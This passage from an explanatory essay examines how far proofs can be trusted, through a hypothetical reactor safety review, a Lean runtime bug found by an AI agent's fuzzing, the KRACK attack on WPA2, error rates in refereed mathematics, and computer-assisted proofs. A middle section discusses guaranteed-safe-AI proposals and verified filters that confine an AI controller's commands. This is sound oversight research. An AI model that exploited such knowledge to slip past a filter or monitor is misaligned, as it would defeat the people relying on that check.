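"Testing provides confidence. Proof provides a guarantee," de Moura wrote. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a programmer tested the extent of that guarantee in April. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the testing would not learn of the proof and give up early. The agent, also Claude, ran the program 105,823,818 times on deliberately distorted inputs and found no memory errors in the code compiled from Lean. Such errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, are often exploited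 by attackers.

It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The code accepted whatever size an archive listed for its contents, so a 156-byte file that listed several billion gigabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime set aside 24 + *n* bytes of memory. It kept this sum as a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible *n*, which is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore set aside

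$$(24 + 2^{64} - 1) \bmod 2^{64} = 23$$

bytes, and the program could then write far more than 23 bytes into that space. A small malicious archive was enough to trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. Lean's release notes (2026) list a correction dated 14 April that turns the overflow into an ordinary out-of-memory error.

Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which covers the compression functions and assumes the runtime works correctly. The clean result for the proved code is also less informative than it looks. Lean prevents many memory errors even in programs with no theorems, so the proof isn't the only reason for the result. The tests also looked mainly for crashes and memory errors rather than checking that the right data comes back, which is what the theorem is about.

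Buyers face a practical difficulty because the name lean-zip covers both proved and unproved code, and a file from outside reaches the unproved code first. The official can ask the supplier for a diagram of the whole reactor system with the proved parts marked. She can use it to follow a pressure reading from the sensor through the cable, the converter and the network to the controller, and ask at each stage what would happen if the reading arrived late, twice or not at all.

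### Two true theorems and an insecure network

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts has been proved secure. WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks, has two main parts. In the first, called the four-way handshake, a device and an access point, such as a home router, exchange four messages to agree on a secret key. In the second, the device uses the key to encrypt what it sends. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with and replays the messages. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure, provided that the device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

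In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens announced an attack on WPA2 called KRACK. When a device receives the third handshake message, it installs the key and sets its packet number to zero. An attacker who blocks the device's reply makes the access point send the third message again. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets its packet number to zero, so it starts to reuse packet numbers with that key.

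To encrypt a packet *p*, the device turns the key and the packet number into a string of bits *s*. It then sends *p* ⊕ *s*, which is *p* with a bit flipped wherever *s* has a 1. If it encrypts two packets with the same *s*, an attacker can combine the results:

$$(p_1 \oplus s) \oplus (p_2 \oplus s) = p_1 \oplus p_2$$

The string *s* has cancelled out. If the attacker knows what the first packet contained, perhaps because it was a routine message, they can read the second.

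The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about the handshake is still true, but its model left out the moment when the device installs the key. The theorem about the encryption is also true, but the way devices responded to the handshake made its assumption false. In *Falling through the KRACKs*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2017) writes that people had looked closely at each part but apparently not at the two together. He partly blames the standards body, IEEE, whose documents were hard for outside researchers to obtain and did not formally describe how the handshake should run.

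Repairing WPA2 took several attempts. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) found that attackers could still cause some keys to be reinstalled, and they urged researchers to formally model the standard, which is more than 3,000 pages long. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) produced the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK, fifteen years after the handshake proof. They also gave the first argument that the patched protocol is secure.

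The reactor could have a fault of the same kind. Suppose the controller's proof assumes that every reading is new, and the network supplier has proved that no reading is ever lost. The network may prevent losses by resending any reading that isn't acknowledged, and the controller may then mistake an old reading for a new one while the pressure climbs. For each assumption, the official should ask which component is supposed to make it true, and whether anyone has examined that component together with the one that relies on it, including during restarts.

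### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to use safety proofs to control AI systems far more powerful than a reactor controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, open to inspection, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a probability, for example that the chance of a given harm is below one in a million, but this doesn't include the chance that the world model is wrong. The reactor proof is a small example of this approach, with the plant equations as the world model and 80 bar as the specification.

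Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the match between its symbols and the world. For the dangers that worry people most, such as an AI system that helps design a pathogen, he argues that nobody can model the biology in enough detail or measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He adds that supplying a proof with a machine is not enough, because someone has to inspect the machine to confirm that it is the one the proof describes.

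Supporters answer that a world model only has to allow for everything that could happen (*W* ⊆ *M*), not predict it in detail. This is a good answer for the reactor, where a limit on the reaction's heat can replace a description of every molecule. It is much weaker for an AI system that gives advice to millions of people. A model loose enough to allow for everything they might do with the advice would also allow for disasters, so there would be no safety theorem to prove. Dickson seems right about such cases but too pessimistic about machines that engineers can design to be predictable.

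Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put the approach into practice through a programme with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, originally planned to spend £18 million of this on specialised machine learning. He cancelled that part, he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the same abilities anyway. He suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a new test case. ARIA has since made Nora Ammann the programme's director and Dalrymple a technical advisor.

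The revised plan from May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof, starting with applications in cybersecurity. The original programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI systems should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on this has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

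Ammann's plan partly answers Dickson by continually checking the world model against observations while the system runs and raising an alarm if they stop matching. This helps if the mismatch appears before the harm does and the system has a safe state to switch to. She treats his point about inspection as an open problem, because a regulator needs reason to believe "that the proof actually pertains to the system in question".

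Proofs about AI systems themselves have mostly concerned small ones. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues examined an experimental system that advises drones on how to avoid collisions. The system has 45 neural networks with 300 artificial neurons each, whereas large language models have billions of adjustable numbers. The researchers proved, for instance, that most of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Even proofs like these can fail to hold for the program that actually runs. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that some verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round their results. They exploited the rounding to find inputs that a network misclassified even though a verifier had declared them safe.

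For a large network that controls a power grid, Ammann says, a direct proof of stability "may not be tractable". She favours certificates, which are hard to find and easy to check. For the reactor, a certificate could be a function *B* that assigns a number to every state *x* of the plant and meets three conditions:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every state in which the plant may start.
- *B*(*x*) > 0 for every state in which the pressure is above 80 bar.
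- If *B*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *B* is also at most 0 in the next state.

The states where *B* is at most 0 are then the set of safe states that the reactor proof needs. An AI system can use any method to search for *B*, since the checker only has to confirm the three conditions.

The last condition still depends on what the controller does, and it may be very hard to confirm if the controller is a large network. Engineers can avoid this problem by putting a small filter program between the AI system and the plant. The filter blocks any command that would take the plant out of the safe set and substitutes a safe one. The proof is then about the filter, and it holds whatever commands the AI system sends. The official should find out whether the supplier's theorem is about the AI system or about a filter. If it is about a filter, the company can update the AI system without a new proof, but there must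 be no way to send commands to the valves except through the filter.

### The reactor's assumptions

The official can now go through her list with the plant's engineers. Some of the entries are assumptions that the supplier's summary left out.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is never wrong by more than 1 bar | It drifts with age, or deposits block the tube that connects it to the vessel | Calibration records, and comparison with a second sensor of a different make |
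| The relief valve opens within two seconds | Corrosion or residue makes it stick | Timed openings under pressure, just before maintenance as well as just after |
| A new reading arrives every second | The network delays a reading or repeats an old one | Logs of gaps, and a test in which someone unplugs the cable |
| The reaction never gives off heat faster than the stated rate | The feed is impure, or the stirrer stops and unreacted chemicals build up | Laboratory measurements on the worst mixture that could plausibly occur |
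| The plant starts in its normal state | Operators restart it after an emergency with chemicals still in the vessel | A lock that prevents a start until the vessel passes a check |
| Only the proved controller operates the valves | An operator overrides it, or an attacker sends commands | Records of past overrides, and an attempted break-in by hired specialists |

Some of these failures would matter much more than others. The repaired theorem allows 1 bar for sensor error, so if the sensor is off by 3 bar, the pressure could reach 82 bar. If the valve takes ten seconds to open instead of two, the pressure could keep rising at 6 bar per second for another eight seconds, adding 48 bar and reaching 128. The official should therefore spend more of her three months on the valve than on the sensor, unless the vessel is close to bursting at 82 bar.

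The company can also watch for broken assumptions while the plant runs. The pressure should never rise by more than 6 bar in a second, and each of two successive readings may be wrong by 1 bar, so one reading should never be more than 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 bar above the last. If it is, some assumption has failed, and the plant should shut down before anyone works out which. If two sensors that should each be right to within 1 bar differ by more than 2 bar, at least one of them is wrong. Neither check would reveal a relief valve that has seized during months of normal running, when the controller had no reason to open it, so someone has to open the valve on a schedule and time how long it takes to open.

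## How often proofs read by experts turn out wrong

Some of the assumptions on an axiom list may be theorems from journals. Suppose the reactor supplier's engineers needed a published result about how fast heat can build up in a stirred vessel, and they declared it as an assumption and cited the article instead of formalising its proof. The plant's engineers can't test a general theorem the way they can time a valve, so the official has little to go on except the supplier's remark that the article is peer-reviewed, meaning that the journal asked at least one other expert, called a referee, to assess it before publication.

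### What a referee checks

A mathematics referee could in principle check the entire argument, because it is all in the paper or in papers it cites. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) examines what referees do in practice, using interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and about a hundred referees' reports. Most papers go to a single referee, because editors think it wasteful to have two people do such slow work. The editors estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent 50 hours or even six weeks on one.

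Few referees read line by line. They look for the outline of the argument and then study the steps where they expect trouble. One said they might open a 70-page paper at page 37, because they had worked on the problem and knew where the hard part had to be. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

This is a sensible way to spend an expert's time, and it is good at exposing methods that are too weak for the result, but it often misses slips in routine steps, where neither the author nor the referee expects them. Zeilberger (2026) reports, for example, that when Google DeepMind formalised one of his papers, the process exposed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma, a minor theorem used to prove a larger one. The lemma was true and the repair was easy. He thinks the referees probably read the passage a little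 too fast because they already believed the lemma.

According to Greiffenhagen, referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. More often they find a gap, a step they cannot follow, and ask the author to explain it. The author usually can. Occasionally the author remains convinced that the step is right, the referee is not convinced, and neither can settle the matter.

In *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth* (2008), the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson takes a harsher view: "Many (I think most) papers in most refereed journals are not refereed." He describes a referee who reads the introduction and the theorems, glances at the proofs and recommends publication. He offers this opinion without data, but some of Greiffenhagen's editors said much the same about lower-ranked journals. In an earlier survey of 13 editors by Geist and colleagues, only about half expected referees to check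 every detail.

Editors at top journals first ask senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on whether a result matters, and send the paper for checking only if the answer is favourable, as Greiffenhagen explains in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*. A famous professor's praise for the heat theorem may therefore mean only that the result would be important if it were correct.

### Counting the errors

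Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of refereed papers and had specialists check every proof, so the available figures come from less direct methods.

In 2013 Joseph Grcar published a study of how often mathematics journals print corrections to their papers. He found that they print very few, and that mathematics is not notably freer of error than other fields, according to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. A count of corrections misses most errors, because an error reaches it only if someone notices the error, someone reports it and the journal prints the correction. If *e* is the share of papers with a serious error, the share with a printed correction is

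$$c = e \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{reported, if noticed}) \times P(\text{printed, if reported}).$$

As an example with invented figures, if 30 per cent of papers have errors (*e*), the chance of noticing an error is 20 per cent, and each of the other two factors is one half, then the correction rate *c* is 1.5 per cent. The rate would be the same in a field where only 2 per cent of papers had errors and journals corrected three-quarters of them.

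Each of these probabilities may well be too low. Greiffenhagen's editors said that mistakes usually come to light when someone tries to use a result, so a mistake in a paper that nobody uses may never be found. An author who finds a mistake may correct the online version without telling the journal. Cain (2007), in *Reliable Research Literature*, complained that some journals ignore reports of serious errors or even obstruct corrections.

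The computer scientist Leslie Lamport counted errors without relying on corrections. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), he used 84 reviews of published papers that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, had written for *Mathematical Reviews*. Bergman was one of its few reviewers who read the papers carefully. Lamport judged that 28 of the 84 papers, a third, contained a serious error. He counted only false statements that the author had believed and could not easily correct. In 11 papers, about 13 per cent, a result was itself wrong. At least two of these 11 had taken the mistake from other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong.

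These figures are weak evidence about mathematics in general, as Lamport admits, because they come from one reviewer in one branch of algebra. Even a random sample of 84 papers would only narrow the true rate to between about 24 and 44 per cent. Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, some 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors both times, but the second time he decided a borderline case to match his earlier total. The true rate among the papers Bergman reviewed may also be higher than a third, since he could report only the errors he noticed.

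Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated system over more than 65,000 papers on the preprint server arXiv. It flagged errors in 6.1 per cent of the category theory papers and 11.4 per cent of the dynamical systems papers. It also flagged errors in seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. arXiv includes papers that no referee has read, so these are not error rates for refereed work. Both rates are lower than Lamport's figure of a third, perhaps because Bergman noticed subtler mistakes than the software did.

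Formalisation is the most thorough method because the kernel checks every step, including those a reader might accept as plausible. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) covers a proof of about a hundred pages, for a theorem behind a celebrated result about quantum computation. In formalising it, AI agents had to repair two conditions in the published statement and several errors in the intermediate estimates. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the original papers, and none of the differences he investigated established an error in the papers. The papers could still contain errors, because Lean needs only some correct proof, and an AI system that proves a step differently may never reveal that the printed step was wrong.

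People mostly choose famous theorems to formalise, and famous papers are a poor guide to the rest. They tend to be long and difficult, which leaves more room for mistakes, but they also have many more readers to catch those mistakes. Mathematicians also retell striking failures for decades, such as Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four colour theorem. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists dozens of flawed proofs, including proofs of theorems that their authors retracted from the *Annals of Mathematics* and *Inventiones Mathematicae*, two of the most prestigious journals. The list shows that good journals sometimes print incorrect proofs, but it does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many other papers readers checked as carefully and found sound. In *Proofs*, Bernstein asks people who call errors rare to say how rare, and has begun to measure the rate in recent papers on algorithms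 for attacking cryptographic systems.

The number of known errors also depends on how hard people look. For more than fifty years, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books. In November 2026 he paused new reports because readers with AI tools were sending them faster than he could read them (Knuth 2026, *Moratorium*). Most were repeats, and the increase came from more checking rather than from any decline in the books.

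### Voevodsky, Wiles and the finite simple groups

Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. Fukui recounts that Voevodsky discovered, years after publication, that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong, and that a well-known paper of his from 1991 made a false claim. Bernstein quotes Voevodsky's explanation that a trusted author's technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. Voevodsky spent his last years on foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

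The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed agreed that referees go easier on authors with good records. Some defended the practice, saying that refereeing would break down if every paper got as much scrutiny as a new PhD's. So a careful author with a good reputation makes fewer mistakes, but referees are more likely to miss the ones that remain. The official will learn more by asking who else has worked through the heat theorem than by asking how eminent its author is.

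The review of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he announced in June 1993, shows refereeing at its best. Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent that summer on the manuscript and emailed Wiles questions almost every day. Wiles answered most of them easily, until one exposed "a fundamental flaw", in the words of a history of the proof quoted by Greiffenhagen. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later, and the *Annals* published the proof in May 1995.

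Katz missed the flaw when he attended a lecture course that Wiles gave on the proof. He found it later as a referee, when he was no more expert but had the text, months to study it, and an author who had to answer his questions. Fukui points out how unusual these circumstances were, since this was the most important result in decades. A paper about heat in stirred vessels will not attract such attention by itself, but a regulator can pay a specialist to study it for a summer and require the supplier to answer the specialist's questions.

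Some proofs are too long for any referee to check. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about a hundred mathematicians. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The finite simple groups are the ones from which all finite groups are built, roughly as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions.

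Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one case, the "quasithin" groups, was still open. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who reread the old papers to write an exposition, kept finding mistakes, though he could always fix them. Nathanson argues that until Gorenstein did so, the theorems in those papers were only unproven assertions.

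In October 2026 the company Axiom Math formalised the whole classification of finite simple groups in 24 days, using dozens of AI agents and 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the problems found were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). There were also 34 more noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps to show that no group is missing from the list. Its 1986 proof depended on a false assertion, as Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), but the theorem is true and Axiom found another proof. Elsewhere the formal proof follows the original, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

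The experts were right about the list, although the written proof had gaps for forty years. They had other reasons to believe the list, including long searches that found no further groups. Some doubt remains about the formal statement. Kevin Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it.

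### When the theorem itself is false

Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups both held up after errors were found in their proofs, and this seems to be the usual outcome. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* relies mostly on anecdotes, but it finds that flawed proofs of true claims are much more common than false claims. Lamport's figures support this less strongly, since 11 of the 28 flawed papers had wrong results.

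The encryption method OCB2 was meant to keep a message secret and let the recipient detect any tampering. Phillip Rogaway published a proof of its security in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization later made it a standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof. They also presented attacks, which Bernstein quotes them as calling "practical", that let an attacker forge a message the recipient would accept as genuine. The proof could not be repaired, because OCB2 lacked the property Rogaway thought he had proved. Bernstein lists a similar case, XCB, a method used in disk encryption that had a security proof from 2007. In 2024 researchers reported that the proof was wrong and that XCB lacked the security it was supposed to provide.

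A safety proof is more exposed to this kind of failure than most pure mathematics. Mathematicians usually try to prove claims they already have reason to believe, because of examples or a fit with other theorems, and those reasons remain if the proof turns out to be wrong. A new encryption method or reactor controller has no such history, so the proof may be most of the evidence. Engineers also tend to remove whatever a proof shows to be unnecessary. If the heat theorem implies that a smaller relief valve is enough, the company may fit one, removing the margin that would have made an error in the theorem harmless.

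Errors that mathematicians call minor can matter more in a plant. If a theorem lacks a condition, a mathematician can fix it by adding the condition. But if the heat theorem holds only while the stirrer is turning, and the published version leaves this out, the vessel could burst when the stirrer stops.

### What "peer-reviewed" tells the official

The official can infer from the word "peer-reviewed" that at least one specialist probably spent a day or two on the article, found it plausible and saw nothing fatal, but not that anyone checked every step. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty", which seems about right. Nathanson notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, waits two years after a solution appears in a refereed journal before awarding the prize, and also requires general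 acceptance by mathematicians. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture was published without gaining that acceptance.

A proof's age is a reason to trust it only if people have been reading it, and sometimes not even then. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in algebra that many mathematicians later used. Amnon Neeman described a counterexample to it in 2002, according to Bernstein's list. How readers check a proof matters more than how many there are, since one reader who works as Katz did in the summer of 1993 is worth more than a large audience at a lecture. The official could ask people who have worked through the heat theorem which steps gave them trouble.

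Other people's use of a result is good evidence that it is correct when a mistake would have shown up in that use. A mathematician who builds on a false theorem may eventually derive something that contradicts a known fact. But someone who encrypts files with OCB2 will notice nothing wrong, because the files decrypt correctly whether or not an attacker could forge one. Similarly, the plants' accident-free record is weak evidence for the heat theorem if none of them came near the conditions in which it might fail.

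The best evidence for a safety claim is usually that capable people have tried to break it and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on who they were, how long they spent and whether they stood to gain by succeeding. The absence of known attacks shows little by itself, since OCB2 went fourteen years before anyone published a successful one. The official could pay a chemical engineer and a mathematician to look for a mixture, vessel shape or stirring speed that makes the heat theorem false.

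She could also ask the supplier to formalise the theorem, which would remove it from the axiom list. This is now a reasonable request. In 2026 Fukui, a psychiatrist who had never written Lean, submitted a paper on a famous problem about magic squares to a journal. The reviewer suspected an error but did not look for it, and advised him to formalise the argument. He did so over some months, with AI agents doing most of the typing, and found a claim that his manuscript had never proved.

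## Proofs that rest on computer calculation: the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Fukui's argument was ordinary mathematics that a patient person could read from beginning to end. Other proofs include a calculation far too long for anyone to read, and the reactor proof could easily be one of them. Suppose the supplier's engineers had to show that no single step leads out of the set of safe states, so they divided the set into 40 million small boxes, each a narrow range of pressure, temperature and feed, and wrote a C++ program to test every box. The program reported that all of them passed. Lean did not run this calculation, so the result is on the axiom list as an unproved assumption.

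The official could trust the program once she knows how the engineers guarded against mistakes in it. She could ask someone else to rewrite it, more simply if possible. Or she could require the supplier to formalise the calculation, so that Lean checks it with the rest of the proof. Mathematicians faced the same choice with the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, and over several decades they tried all three on both.

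### Kempe's chains

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later.

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the one with the fewest countries. Four colours are then enough for every smaller map. Let *d* be the number of neighbours a country has. For a map of a whole globe on which no more than three countries meet at a point, a formula of Euler's implies that

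$$\sum (6 - d) = 12,$$

where the sum runs over all the countries. At least one term must be positive, so at least one country has five neighbours or fewer. Kempe removed this country, coloured the smaller map with four colours, and tried to put the country back.

If the country has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is left over for it. Suppose it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Consider the chain of all countries connected to the red neighbour through red and green countries only. If the green neighbour is not in this chain, swapping red and green throughout the chain turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. If the green neighbour is in the chain, the chain separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of blue and yellow countries that starts from the blue neighbour then cannot reach the yellow one, so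 swapping the colours along that chain frees blue.

For a country with five neighbours, Kempe swapped colours twice. Heawood found a map on which each swap works alone but the two together give neighbouring countries the same colour. Heawood's map can still be coloured with four colours, so it refuted Kempe's proof but not the theorem.

### Appel and Haken's proof

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with a much larger version of Kempe's argument. Instead of a single country with five neighbours, they used a long list of configurations, which are particular arrangements of neighbouring countries. The list is unavoidable, meaning that every map contains at least one of the configurations. Each configuration is reducible, meaning that the smallest map needing five colours cannot contain it. Such a map would have to contain a configuration that it cannot contain, so it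 does not exist. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* gives the number of configurations as 1,482, though some later papers give 1,476.

A computer checked that the configurations were reducible. For each one, a program went through every way of colouring the ring of countries around it. For most configurations, it then looked for a way to extend each colouring to the countries inside, if necessary after swaps like Kempe's. A ring of 14 countries, the largest size in the proof, has 199,291 colourings if those that differ only in the names of the colours count as one. The work took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

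Appel and Haken checked by hand that the list was unavoidable. They gave each country with *d* neighbours a charge of 6 − *d*, which made the total charge 12, and moved charge between nearby countries by fixed rules. Moving charge does not change the total, so some country has a positive charge at the end. They showed, in hundreds of pages of cases, that the map near such a country always contains a configuration from the list. Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, helped with the checking, according to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020).

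Most criticism of Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem was about its use of a computer, but the errors that readers found were in the part that people had checked by hand. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, recalled that some mathematicians thought using a computer "was cheating" (Rachel Thomas, *Welcome to the maths lab*, 2004). The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the whole proof. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40 per cent of the unavoidability argument for a thesis and found a significant mistake. Appel and Haken corrected it and several others in their 1989 book.

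Robertson, Sanders and colleagues still had doubts in the 1990s. They thought the use of a computer might be a necessary evil, but they were more disturbed that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked the whole hand argument. They started to read it, soon gave up, and devised their own proof on the same plan, which they published in 1997. It has 633 configurations and only 32 rules for moving charge, and programs check both halves of the argument. The programs total fewer than 3,000 lines, which a determined reader can get through. Robertson and colleagues (2014) released them with their data in *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem*, and acknowledged that the 1997 article gave no proof of two lemmas, only the assertion that a computer had verified them.

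### Gonthier's formal proof

Anyone who accepted the 1997 proof still had to trust the programs, the compiler, and the written argument connecting the programs' output to the theorem. In 2000 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, used the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) to prove that part of the code met its specification. He concluded that the only way to check the specification itself was to formalise the whole theorem. The next part of the proof relies on what the specification guarantees, so it could not be completed if the specification were wrong.

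Gonthier finished his proof in 2005. *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* explains that it is largely based on the 1997 proof, but that he rewrote the programs in Coq. Readers therefore no longer had to trust the old C programs, their compiler, people's checking of hundreds of cases, or the written argument linking the calculation to the theorem. They still had to trust Coq and the software and hardware it runs on, and to check that the formal statement was about maps and colours in the usual sense. According to Gonthier, a person has to review only the statement, and Coq checks the other 99.8 per cent.

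New proofs are not automatically formalised, even for this theorem. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) gives another proof, which uses 2,822 configurations so that all of them can be of one simple type. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger theorem, which lets a computer colour large maps much faster. Its proof uses more than 8,200 configurations and relies on C++ programs that take a couple of hours on a 256-core machine.

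Inoue and colleagues give two reasons for not supplying a formal proof. A proof assistant would need an accepted formal account of C++, and the calculation is much bigger than Gonthier's. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because Gonthier did not verify anyone's C code either, but the size of the calculation is a real obstacle. They wrote a detailed description of each program so a reader can check the description as mathematics and compare it with the code. They also asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to check the work, but say this "is no guarantee of correctness".

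Trusting a program seems reasonable in this case. If the new theorem were false, the colouring method might fail on some map, and anyone could see the failure by looking for neighbours of the same colour. If a proof of a reactor's safety were false, people might discover the error only when the reactor left its safe set, which would do much more harm.

### Kepler's oranges

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. The density is the fraction of space that the balls fill. In the pyramid, the centres of the balls lie at the corners of imaginary cubes and in the middle of each face. If the balls have radius 1, the diagonal of a face is 4, so each side of a cube is 2√2 and its volume is 16√2. A cube contains an eighth of each of its eight corner balls and half of each of its six face balls, which makes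 four balls in all. The density is therefore

$$\frac{4 \times \tfrac{4}{3}\pi}{16\sqrt{2}} = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}} \approx 0.74.$$

Proving that no other arrangement is denser is much harder. Balls can be packed more tightly than this around a single ball, and a proof has to show that such tight packing cannot continue throughout space. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang claimed a proof, and Thomas Hales published counterexamples to parts of it. In 1998 Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof, with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

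Their proof first reduces the problem to one ball and its immediate neighbours. It represents each possible cluster as a graph, a network of points and lines in which the points stand for the neighbouring balls. One program listed about 5,000 graphs that a counterexample to the conjecture might have. Other programs then ruled them out one by one, using about a thousand inequalities.

The programs had to prove each inequality for every value in a range. Testing many values would not prove this, since the inequality might fail between them. Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a program might have to prove that *x* − arctan *x* is positive for every *x* from 1 to 2. On this range arctan *x* is at most 1.108, so the expression is at least 1 − 1.108 = −0.108, which does not prove the claim. The program can then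 split the range in half. From 1 to 1.5, arctan *x* is at most 0.983, so the expression is at least 0.017. From 1.5 to 2, it is at least 1.5 − 1.108 = 0.392. Both bounds are positive, which proves the claim. The program always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding cannot make a false claim look true.

The Kepler inequalities have up to six variables, so the programs had to split boxes in up to six dimensions, sometimes very many times, instead of splitting a line. The reactor supplier used the same idea in three dimensions, with 40 million boxes.

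### Twelve referees and 99 per cent

Hales writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2022) that he had hoped for swift publication because of the conjecture's history of false proofs. The *Annals* appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, who held a seminar on the proof in Budapest over three years. In 2003 they reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". He told a meeting at the Royal Society the next year, "We failed," but added that "everywhere they looked it was just as Hales said".

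The referees had studied the logic of the programs and tested many particular claims, but they could not check all the code and its output. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) reports that Hales had written more than 50,000 lines in several programming languages, and that Ferguson's separate programs came to 137,000 lines, many of them copies of one another. Hales and Ferguson had compared their results to catch bugs, but they had also rewritten much of the code to run faster on the computers of the 1990s, often without explaining how it worked. At least one calculation that the proof cites by number cannot be found by searching the website that holds the code.

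The program that listed the graphs was about 2,000 lines of Java, and the referees gave it only "a passing glance". If the program had missed a graph, the proof would have missed a possible counterexample. The 99 per cent figure was an expert judgement, not a calculation, by people who had found no errors in the parts they examined.

The *Annals* published a shortened version of the proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006. The editors of the *Annals* had planned to print a warning with the shortened version but left it out, according to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*.

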